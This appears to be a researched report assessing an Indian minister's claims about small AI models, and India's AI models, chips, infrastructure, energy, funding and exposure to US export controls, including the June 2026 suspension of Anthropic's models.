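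India's position improved a month later, when Sarvam announced two much larger models at the New Delhi summit. *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that Sarvam trained both from scratch, entirely in India, on GPUs provided through the IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam also released the weights, the finished values of the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models.

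Both models use a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of a model into separate parts and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion for each token. It therefore needs only about a tenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size, though the computer still has to hold the whole model in memory.

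Artificial Analysis combines several tests of a model's abilities into one score. Among open models of around 100 billion parameters, the results in April 2026 were:

| Model | Developer's country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | France | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 23 |
| INTELLECT-3 | United States | 22 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 18 |

None of these was a frontier model, so India's best result was below the middle of a group well behind the leaders. GLM-4.5-Air and gpt-oss-120B were also more than six months old by then. Artificial Analysis says all four rivals use more parameters per token than Sarvam's model, which would partly explain its score. This appears to be wrong for gpt-oss-120B, which uses only about 5 billion.

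Sarvam 105B did better at tasks in which a model acts as an agent, scoring 25 against 21 for GLM-4.5-Air and 20 for INTELLECT-3. But on a difficult test of programming through the command line, it completed 1.5 per cent of the tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5 per cent. Sarvam 105B also made many errors because it tended to answer factual questions it should have declined. The smaller Sarvam 30B scored 12 overall, against 30 for the best model of its size in the comparison, which was Chinese.

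The government still has reason to be pleased with these results. Sarvam M had scored 8, so the company more than doubled its score while moving from a French base model to one it trained itself. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) argues that India needs models trained on its own languages, data and circumstances, and general tests measure little of how well a model handles these.

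Sarvam released an improved version on 22 November 2026. 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, reported that the model's average score on eight of Sarvam's own tests of conversational agents had risen from 42.6 to 73.9 since February. Its average score on Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1. Sarvam cut the price from $0.44 to $0.15 per million tokens, and a compressed version fits on a single Nvidia graphics card.

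Sarvam says its new model performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for much less money, according to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Flash-Lite is Google's line of small, cheap models, so Sarvam itself is aiming below the frontier. In *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, Kanchwala described a project for a model of more than a trillion parameters, which Sarvam had announced but not released.

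### Models: competition for India's languages

BharatGen's newer model, Param2, has 17 billion parameters, uses 2.4 billion of them per token, and covers English and all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. Smaller projects have followed. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model built mainly for Tamil. When its developers searched in October 2026, they found no larger public model trained from scratch with Tamil as its main language. Most open Tamil models are adapted from foreign ones, such as Meta's Llama 2.

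A fairly small model can therefore still be the first of its kind in Indian languages, but foreign companies see the same opportunity. Nvidia added a stage of training on Indian languages to one of its open models, as *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains. Natural text is scarce in many of these languages, so Nvidia's researchers used a Google model to translate English documents. They produced about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve languages and 327 billion in ten others. By comparison, Sarvam-1 was trained on about 4 trillion tokens in total, including English.

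Translated text may carry over American subjects and turns of phrase, so Indian developers could still do better with local material. Sarvam also hopes to win customers in a market crowded with global companies by adapting its models to their needs and helping to install them (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*). It has since begun selling access to foreign models as well as its own. Critics called this a retreat from its founding purpose, according to 葉, but its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said that selling foreign models did not conflict with training new models.

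Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that India was "not yet pushing the AI frontier" and had more immediate reason to think about wider adoption and its consequences (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026). The test scores support the first point, and the second is close to what Vaishnaw had told the panel, that returns come from putting AI to use and not from building a very large model.

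### Chips

Making a chip takes three main steps. Engineers design it, a fabrication plant prints the circuits on a disc of silicon, and a packaging plant cuts the disc up, encases the pieces and tests them. India is strong in design. By common estimates, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, but most work for foreign companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia, which own the designs.

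India has made less progress in the other two layers. In late 2021 the government began a programme of about $10 billion to attract chip makers, and by the time of the Davos panel it had approved ten projects, most of them for packaging. One of the packaging companies, CG Semi, opened a pilot line in the state of Gujarat in August 2025. The most ambitious project was a fabrication plant that India's Tata Electronics was building in the same state with Powerchip of Taiwan.

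Tata and Powerchip designed that plant to make chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older, which go into cars, screens and household appliances. A smaller number means a newer generation with more circuits in the same space, and Nvidia has its leading AI chips made in Taiwan with processes of the 4-nanometre class. The plant would give India experience and a supply of useful parts, but Indian AI companies would still need imported GPUs.

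The United States has the leading designers of AI chips among the countries compared here. China makes its own AI processors, but export controls limit it to older methods than Taiwan's. South Korea, with about one twenty-eighth of India's population, makes most of the high-speed memory that GPUs need. India has no comparable product, so chips are probably the layer where "very good progress" is least informative about its position.

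### Infrastructure

Vaishnaw told the panel that GPU availability was "the biggest constraint" on spreading AI. His answer was the shared pool of 38,000 GPUs, which India assembled without buying most of the hardware. The government put private suppliers on an approved list and subsidises what users pay them. He said the cost was about a third of that in most countries. The Press Information Bureau gives a price of under 100 rupees an hour, against more than 200 elsewhere, which is closer to half. The government has also quoted a lower price of 65 rupees, which would support his figure.

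Sarvam has already trained its two large models on the pool. The government's best argument for it is that students and small companies could never afford such equipment themselves. But 38,000 GPUs is only about one for every 38,000 Indians. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 in a single data centre in Memphis by the middle of 2025. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000, although this too was a commitment that would take years to fulfil.

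The government's claims about infrastructure mix finished work with promises. In February 2026 they stood as follows, according to the Press Information Bureau:

| Item | State |
|---|---|
| 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs (Google's AI chips) in the shared pool | Available |
| About 960 megawatts of data-centre capacity | Running |
| 3,000 advanced GPUs for sensitive government uses | Under construction |
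| Google's 1-gigawatt AI centre in the port city of Visakhapatnam, 1.25 trillion rupees | Commitment |
| Microsoft's data centres and AI training, 1.5 trillion rupees | Commitment |
| Amazon's cloud services and other AI projects, 2.9 trillion rupees | Commitment, by 2030 |
| 9.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity | Projection for 2030 |

The 960 megawatts cover every kind of data centre, including those that store bank records or run websites. A recent advanced Nvidia GPU draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. If all 38,000 GPUs in the pool were of that kind, they would draw about 50 megawatts, or 5 per cent of the total. Google's planned centre would have twenty times the capacity those GPUs need.

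Electricity use gives a rough estimate of India's share of the world's computing. Running at full load all year, India's 960 megawatts of data centres would use 8.4 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours). Data centres worldwide used a little over 400 terawatt-hours in 2024, nearly half of it in the United States and about a quarter in China. India's share was therefore about 2 per cent at most, although it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Its share of AI computing is probably lower, because American companies have built most of the largest AI centres.

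If the 2030 projection is right, India's capacity will have grown nearly tenfold. Its share of global capacity will grow much less, because other countries are building too. The three largest commitments in the table also come from American companies, which will decide what to run in their buildings and whom to serve.

### Energy

India as a whole should be able to supply the electricity. Data centres with a load of 9.2 gigawatts would add less than 4 per cent to its record peak demand of about 250 gigawatts. By late 2025 the country had around 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, about half of it from non-fossil sources.

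Data centres need power around the clock, but a large part of India's new generating capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. Coal still generates most of the country's electricity. A company that wants constant, clean power has to pay for batteries, hydroelectric storage or a mix of sources. It also needs a grid connection that can deliver as much power as a city uses to a single site.

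Electricity is a small part of the price of renting a GPU. At 8 rupees per kilowatt-hour, roughly what Indian businesses pay, running one of those GPUs for an hour costs about 10 rupees. That is around a twentieth of the government's figure for the world rental price, 200 rupees an hour. Most of the rest goes on hardware, buildings, cooling and profit. Cheap power would help India, but it could not make up for expensive or scarce chips.

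China generates about five times as much electricity as India, and the United States more than twice as much. On the panel, Smith said that China could probably bring new supply online faster than others. He said local communities in the United States had blocked $98 billion of private investment in data centres in one quarter of 2025, and people there worried about electricity bills and water. He expected people in other countries to raise the same concerns as data centres spread. The opposition in the United States may give India an opportunity to take projects that Americans do not want, though Saudi Arabia hopes to do the same. Al-Falih, also on the panel, said his country's advantage in energy was "second to none".

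### Money

Private investors put $4.09 billion into Indian AI companies in 2025, about one-seventieth of the American total. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed 5.65 trillion rupees, or somewhat more than $60 billion. Spread over five years, that would be about $12 billion a year, three times what Indian AI companies raised. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the large companies are mostly paying for their own buildings and equipment, not for shares in Indian firms. Still, they suggest that foreign investors are more interested in India as a place to run AI than as a place to invent it.

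Public spending is too small to change this soon. The IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget is less than a tenth of what Google has promised for one site. The Press Information Bureau notes that India's total spending on research and development doubled in ten years, from 602 billion rupees in 2010–11 to 1.27 trillion in 2020–21. Without adjusting for inflation, GDP grew even faster over those years, so research spending fell to about 0.6 per cent of GDP. South Korea spends around 5 per cent.

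## Can models of 20 to 50 billion parameters do 95 per cent of the work?

Small models can do much of the routine work that people give to AI, but Vaishnaw's figure of 95 per cent has no known source, and the available tests suggest a lower share. He was right that a model of 50 billion parameters can run on one GPU. Some models of 30 billion parameters can run at a useful speed without a GPU, but only for one or two people at a time. He also said that the leading makers of very large models might go bankrupt "in the coming years". None had done so by early December 2026.

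### The claims

In the Digital Watch transcript, Vaishnaw makes five claims about the size of models:

1. Companies earn a return on AI by putting it to use, not by building a very large model.
2. Models of 20 or 50 billion parameters can do 95 per cent of the work.
3. A model of 50 billion parameters runs on one GPU.
4. A model of 30 billion parameters is good enough for 80 per cent of the work and needs no GPU.
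5. The makers of very large models might go bankrupt.

The claim about returns is nearly true by definition for companies that buy AI, since a model saves a bank no money until the bank uses it. But Vaishnaw also said that returns come from "deploying the lowest cost solution", which does not follow. A small model that costs $1 and saves $5 of work returns 400 per cent, while a large one that costs $10 and does a harder job worth $100 returns 900 per cent. The cheaper model is clearly better only when both can do the same job.

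Vaishnaw's percentage, and what it measured, changed from one occasion to the next. On stage at Davos, he said small models could do 95 per cent of the work. In an interview reported in News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026), he said they already handled nearly 95 per cent of AI work worldwide. That is hard for outsiders to check, because AI companies seldom publish the size of their models or how much work each one does. At the New Delhi summit in February, his figure was "more than 90 per cent" of use cases, according to *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*. A use case is a kind of task, such as summarising medical records, and some kinds are far more common than others, so 90 per cent of use cases may not be 90 per cent of the work. He cited no source for any of these figures, and no published study seems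 to have reached them.

He was not consistent about India's own models either. He told the panel that India already had models for 95 per cent of the work it needed to do, but he told Business Today in an interview at Davos that India should be able to do "most" of its AI work with its own models in a year's time. According to News On AIR, the 12 models that India was building had between 50 and 120 billion parameters, so most of them were probably larger than the ones he had recommended on stage. ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) that by July 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for support, 12 of which it classed as large language models and 8 as small ones.

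### Does the model fit on one GPU?

Developers can store each parameter of a model in 16, 8 or 4 bits. A byte is 8 bits, so the memory a model takes up is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| 50 billion | 100 GB | 50 GB | 25 GB |
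| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The newer H200 has 141 GB, and AMD's MI300X has 192 GB. A model of 50 billion parameters fits on the H200 and the MI300X at 16 bits, and on all three at 8 bits. Vaishnaw's claim is correct for data-centre GPUs, but not for the graphics card in a typical home computer. India's planned models of 120 billion parameters would need at least two GPUs at 16 bits, even with the MI300X.

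Using fewer bits per parameter makes a model a little less accurate. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-14B, a Chinese model of 14 billion parameters, on graduate-level questions. It scored 54.5 per cent at 16 bits, 52.0 at 8 and 49.0 at 4, while its energy use fell by more than two-thirds. Even at 4 bits (7 GB), it did slightly better than a model of 4 billion parameters at 16 bits (8 GB). Someone with limited memory may therefore do better with a larger model at low precision.

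The GPU also needs memory for the text the model is working on, because the model stores intermediate results for every token. In an invented but typical design, a model with 60 layers stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per number, or about 0.25 MB per token. A conversation of 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book, takes about 8 GB. An H100 that holds a 50-billion-parameter model at 8 bits has 30 GB left, enough for three such conversations at once. It could serve many more people if they asked only short questions.

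### Running a model without a GPU

To write one token, a computer has to read every parameter that the model uses for it from memory. On an ordinary processor, or CPU, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic when there is only one user. The top speed is then roughly:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is how much data the memory can deliver in a second, about 90 GB for a typical new desktop computer. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so if it has 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, the computer must read 15 GB per token. That limits the desktop to at most 6 tokens a second (90 / 15). A mixture-of-experts model of the same size that uses only 3 billion parameters per token requires reading 1.5 GB, which raises the limit to 60 tokens a second.

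| Hardware | Memory bandwidth | Dense model | 3 billion parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop CPU | 90 GB/s | 6 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |
| Apple M4 Max, a chip with a built-in GPU | 546 GB/s | 36 tokens/s | 364 tokens/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 320 tokens/s | 3,200 tokens/s |

Actual speeds are lower than these upper limits, especially in the last column. Six tokens a second is about as fast as most people read English. Many models split Hindi or Tamil words into more tokens than English ones, so text in those languages would appear more slowly. Some models also work through a problem in writing before they answer. If that takes 3,000 tokens, the user waits more than eight minutes for the dense model and 50 seconds for the other.

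The formula leaves out the time a model needs to read a long prompt, which depends mostly on how fast the processor does arithmetic. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) studies a home-automation system that sends a model the full list of devices in a building, an average of 28,122 tokens, whenever someone wants to switch a device on or off. A dense model of 30 billion parameters needs about 60 billion calculations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A CPU that manages 1 trillion calculations a second would take 28 minutes to process the list. The mixture-of-experts model would take just under three minutes. The software can save this work and reuse it until the list changes, but the user has to wait again for each new long document.

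A GPU helps most when it serves many people at once. It can read a parameter from memory once and use it for dozens of users, because it has arithmetic capacity to spare. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a model of 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia B200 GPU, answering 64 questions at a time instead of one cut the energy per question from 6,449 joules to 548. A CPU can group users in the same way, but it soon reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity. The CPU in the example above would need almost four seconds to write one token for each of 64 users of the dense model.

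Vaishnaw may have had an Indian product in mind. In April 2025, IIT Madras (2025), one of India's leading engineering institutes, announced Kompact AI, software from the start-up Ziroh Labs that runs AI models on CPUs. It works with models of fewer than 50 billion parameters and is nearly three times as fast as other CPU systems, according to Outlook Business' *How IIT Madras, Ziroh Labs Are Ditching Expensive GPUs*. Better software can bring a computer closer to the limits in the table, but for a single user it can exceed them only by making the model read fewer bytes per token.

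So his claim holds for one person who has a suitable model and is willing to wait. It is less convincing for a national chatbot, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark later in the session that a lack of GPUs was the biggest constraint on spreading AI. If 80 per cent of the work needed no GPU, the shortage would matter much less. He may have been thinking of training, which needs large numbers of GPUs.

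### How many tasks can small models handle?

The study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues comes closest to testing the 95 per cent claim. They gave more than 20 small models about a million questions, half of them prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best single model answered 71.4 per cent successfully, and at least one model succeeded on 88.7 per cent. A real system would do worse than 88.7 per cent because it would have to guess in advance which model to use.

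Their definition of "small" is also more generous than Vaishnaw's. It covers any model that uses up to 20 billion parameters per token, so it includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was the best of them. These are some of the averages across the four sets of questions:

| Model | Total parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Not published | 80.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 120 billion | 72.0% |
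| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 32 billion | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (Alibaba) | 30 billion | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 14 billion | 60.2% |

Google's model, one of the best in the world at the time, also failed on about a fifth of the questions. Qwen3-32B, which is in Vaishnaw's range, scored 87 per cent as high as Google's model, so the gap is smaller than the raw scores suggest. But Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token and would therefore run well on a CPU, scored only 77 per cent as high. For the ChatGPT prompts, an answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as a larger open model's answer, which is a lower standard than correctness.

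Small models are improving quickly. The best one available in 2023 successfully answered 23.2 per cent of the questions, and the best in 2025 answered 71.3 per cent, so the success rate is probably higher in late 2026. When each question was given to the small model that handled it best, the success rate was over 93 per cent in creative fields but 60 per cent in architecture and engineering.

In the more recent home-automation study, Kasnesis and colleagues compared nine models on five jobs, from working out what a user wants to writing code. The best local model overall was Google's Gemma4 26B, which has 26 billion parameters. On four of the five jobs, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between it and Claude Sonnet 5, a much more expensive model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. On code, Gemma4 26B got 40 of 50 cases right and Claude got all 50.

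The researchers then tried three arrangements in a real building and had a person judge the results. Excluding three cases that failed because of faults elsewhere in the system, the building did what the user wanted in 39 of 43 cases when Claude did everything. Using Claude only for the planning and the code achieved the same success rate at 28 per cent of the cost, while local models alone succeeded in 35 cases. This supports Vaishnaw's view that a company can save money by using small models wherever they are good enough, but the best arrangement still included a large one. The test was small and covered only one kind of work.

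Some of the strongest supporters of small models give lower figures than Vaishnaw's 95 per cent. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) estimated that small models could take over about 60 per cent of the model calls in MetaGPT and 40 per cent in Open Operator, both open-source agents. They based these estimates on judgement, not tests, and defined "small" as less than about 10 billion parameters, so models in Vaishnaw's range of 20 to 50 billion could probably do more. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and very long documents.

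### Long tasks

A model that gets 95 per cent of short questions right may still fail at most long jobs. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model with a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 36 per cent chance of completing the job (0.95^20). At 99 per cent per step, the chance is about 82 per cent. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, but a small difference in reliability still matters more as jobs get longer.

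Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran a smaller test of this kind, with 165 questions that required several steps and tool use. Alibaba's 30-billion-parameter model answered 8.6 per cent of them correctly and its 235-billion-parameter model answered 5.5 per cent, so size alone does not explain the low scores. The test included no leading closed model, and the researchers treated it as a rough check.

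By late 2026, frontier models could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and mathematicians and scientists were using them for research. India's Sarvam 105B, which has about twice as many parameters as the largest models in Vaishnaw's range, had failed nearly all the command-line tasks in April's tests. Long tasks are a small share of what people ask AI to do, so Vaishnaw's 95 per cent could be roughly right as a count of tasks and still leave out the work on which the largest models are furthest ahead.

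### Tasks and economic value

A drug company might use AI to write ten thousand emails and to do one analysis that leads to a new medicine. A small model that could write the emails but not do the analysis would complete more than 99.9 per cent of the tasks but miss most of the value.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to measure the difference by weighting a model's accuracy in each kind of occupation by the related share of American GDP. The best small model succeeded on 89.2 per cent of ordinary chat questions, but by this measure it covered 69.6 per cent of GDP. On reasoning problems, even a model of 235 billion parameters covered only 23.3 per cent. The researchers call these figures upper bounds, since answering questions about a job is much easier than doing it. They also assume that every question within an occupation is worth the same, so their measure would not reflect the extra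 value of the one important analysis at the drug company.

The Indian government has a better argument for small models that doesn't depend on any percentage. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual Economic Survey for 2025-26, argues that India is short of capital, computing power and energy, so pursuing frontier models would cost too much. It recommends models for particular sectors instead. But the chapter also warns that a few countries may shape the technology's direction, standards and prices while most take part mainly as users. Even if only 5 per cent of the work needs frontier models, the countries that control them could have a great deal of influence over the rest.

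### Could the makers of large models go bankrupt?

Vaishnaw had reason to worry about the economics of very large models. *Why AI is thinking small* (2026), an article in IIT Madras's science magazine *Shaastra*, reports that training one can cost more than $1 billion and that competitors may overtake it within months. The Economic Survey 2025-26 cites a projection that some firms will burn half a trillion dollars in cash by 2030, and notes that the head of IBM has questioned whether spending on data centres can pay off.

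In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected revenue to reach an annual rate of a little over $20 billion by the end of that year. In late 2026 revenue was higher but still far below $175 billion a year, and the company was losing money, so it depended on investors and lenders, who could stop funding it. But a company that can raise money or delay its spending can lose money for years without going bankrupt. Google is safer because it can pay for its models from its advertising profits.

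The makers of large models could still earn most of the revenue if small models did 95 per cent of the work. Suppose that small models handle 95 million of every 100 million tokens at $0.15 per million, the price of Sarvam's latest model, and that a frontier model handles the other 5 million at a hypothetical $10 per million. Customers would pay $14.25 for the small models and $50 for the frontier model, so the frontier model's maker would receive 78 per cent of the total. The greater danger for the laboratories is that several of them will offer equally good frontier models and drive down the price. Vaishnaw expected something like this and told Business Today that language models would become a commodity.

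A wave of bankruptcies would also hurt the users of small models. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, which made most of the models in these tests, also build much larger ones. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with versions of its R1 model as small as 1.5 billion parameters. Small models already released would keep working, but new ones would probably improve more slowly.

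## Can India set its own course between the United States and China?

India can only partly set its own course. It can train its own models and run free foreign ones on its own computers, but it relies on American companies for most of its GPUs and for many of the models and cloud services its firms use. In January 2026 Vaishnaw told the panel that India could cope if another country switched off a very large model. In June the US government forced such a switch-off. The damage in India seems to have been small, but Vaishnaw's ministry asked Washington for an assurance against abrupt cut-offs.

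Bremmer was asking about this kind of independence, and the "second grouping" was only his premise. The premise was weak because countries at the top also depend on others. The United States gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan, and Chinese companies have spent years trying to buy American-designed GPUs. Even if Vaishnaw was right about India's group, he still had to answer Bremmer's question.

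### The switch-off argument

He answered it more fully when Bremmer asked what AI could do for India's place in the world. In the Digital Watch transcript, the argument has four steps:

1. A country that owns a very large model can switch it off.
2. India has its own models for 95 per cent of the work it needs to do.
3. Those models need one GPU or none, and many companies and countries make suitable processors.
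4. A very large model therefore gives its owner little geopolitical power.

The conclusion follows only if the other 5 per cent of the work can wait. It also covers only models, but a foreign government could withhold chips or cloud services too.

The harm from losing access to a foreign model depends on how much worse the substitute is and how long it takes to switch. Suppose an Indian company gets 100 rupees of value a day from a foreign model and would get 80 from an Indian one. If the foreign model becomes unavailable for 18 days and the company needs ten days to switch, it loses 10 × 100 + 8 × 20, or 1,160 rupees. If it can switch in one day, it loses 440. Indian models therefore protect a company much better if it has already installed and tested them.

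### Indian firms and American models

Many Indian firms have built on American models instead. Sina's *美国AI禁令，震动印度* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American broadcaster CNBC, describes India's strategy as using its large IT workforce to build applications on foreign base models. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT company, agreed to give Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments, according to Anthropic.

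Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that India is Anthropic's second-largest market. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

This weakens the second step of Vaishnaw's argument where he most needs it, in selling AI services abroad. A firm that has sold a foreign bank an application built on Claude cannot quickly switch to another model. It would have to test the application again, and the bank might not accept a weaker model.

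### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available.

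The order was an export control, a national-security rule that restricts what companies may send abroad. US rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil. So to keep serving Americans under such an order, a company would have to know every user's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

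The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at India.

Access returned in stages. By 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence. The letter came 18 days after the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick said that officials had worked with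 Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had been asked to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first.

The episode partly supports Vaishnaw's position. The day after the order, Indian technology experts saw no direct impact but called the order a wake-up call, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026), a summary of a report in The Hindu BusinessLine. Indian companies could still use older Claude models and those of Anthropic's competitors. But an order that covered every American frontier model, or lasted for years, would be a much harder test of that position.

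### What Washington promised

S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, raised the matter in Washington that month. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI, quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs." An earlier ANI story, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), reported that India was considering building advanced models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure and first wanted assurance that it could rely on them. That concern is hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's remark, "Fair, switch it off."

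Seth (2026) reports in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* that Krishnan said American officials had told him orally that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added, "I think that was an assurance." The wording protects India against losing a model it already has, but doesn't oblige the United States to provide the next one. Indian government sources told ANI on 30 June that Washington wanted to impose some restrictions before new models spread widely.

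IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported on 3 July that the Indian government wanted to join Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations a powerful model for finding flaws in software. India hoped to use the model to test its critical digital infrastructure. This work belongs to the 5 per cent that Vaishnaw left out. It may be a tiny share of what Indians do with AI, but a second-best model is a poor substitute if attackers have a better one.

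At home, the cut-off strengthened the case for spending more on Indian AI. Stan reported proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget. Kumar wrote in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control. Others wanted India to make more use of open-source models, including Chinese ones.

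### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

India's Sarvam 105B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it. Its files are about 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once an Indian company copies the files to its own computers, it can run the model without an internet connection, and the developer has no technical way to stop it. A government could forbid new downloads, but it could not delete copies already on computers in Bengaluru. Some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, also grant irrevocable permission to use the files to anyone who follows the terms.

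Claude is a closed model, so its weights stay on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and users send their questions there. Anthropic can cut off access at any moment, as it did in June.

Open weights therefore give India a real safeguard, but they do not remove every dependence:

| What India has | What a foreign supplier or government can still withhold |
|---|---|
| A downloaded model | Later versions and the developer's corrections |
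| GPUs already in the country | Replacements, newer GPUs and some software updates |
| A model running on a rented foreign cloud | The cloud account, and with it access to the running model |

An Indian start-up that downloads a Chinese model and runs it on Amazon's servers relies on Amazon every day and on China only for updates.

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so India can use Chinese AI without sending data to China. Vaishnaw said in January 2025 that India would host the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers. At about the same time, India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The number of Indian companies using Chinese models today is hard to estimate, because developers usually cannot see who runs their models after downloading them.

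A Chinese model's developers may have trained it to avoid or slant answers on some subjects, such as the disputed border between India and China, and running the model in India does not change that. But a company can test for this and retrain the model on other material, which it could not do with a closed model.

### Where India's chips come from

The third step of Vaishnaw's argument is the weakest. When the government announced the first 18,693 GPUs for the shared pool in January 2025, more than three-quarters were Nvidia H100s and H200s. Google, another American company, designs the pool's TPUs. Nvidia's chips also depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. Many countries take part, as Vaishnaw said, but they help make the same chip, so India needs all of them and cannot choose one over another.

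He also mentioned ordinary CPUs, which run in huge numbers worldwide. This is a better point, since nobody can easily disable a computer that an Indian office already owns. But CPUs are slow when serving many users at once, and India could not train a competitive large model on them.

In January 2025, a year before the Davos panel, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put India in the second of three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies, including Denmark, would have almost unlimited access, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have almost none. Most of the world, including Singapore and Saudi Arabia, was in the second tier with India.

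The rule would have limited each middle-tier country to about 50,000 advanced GPUs up to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that passed a security review. India's pool of 38,000 would have used up most of that, and private purchases would have counted too. Google's planned AI centre in India could hold far more GPUs than the cap would have allowed. American cloud companies could have applied for broader permission to build abroad, so the cap would probably have restricted Indian companies more than American ones.

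In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so India never came under the cap. The same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, could break US export rules. In January 2026 it made Nvidia's H200 eligible for case-by-case sale to China. India gained from the first change but controlled none of them, and Indian companies have to plan data centres several years ahead.

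### The company that lost its digital services

Pranjal Sharma, speaking from the audience, asked whether cases like that of the Indian company "switched off within seconds" were driving countries to seek their own AI. He did not name the company, but the facts fit Nayara Energy, an oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft is a major shareholder.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara's refinery on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia over the war in Ukraine. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reported on 28 July that Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and to products it had paid for in full. According to S&P Global, Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and 7 per cent of the country's fuel stations.

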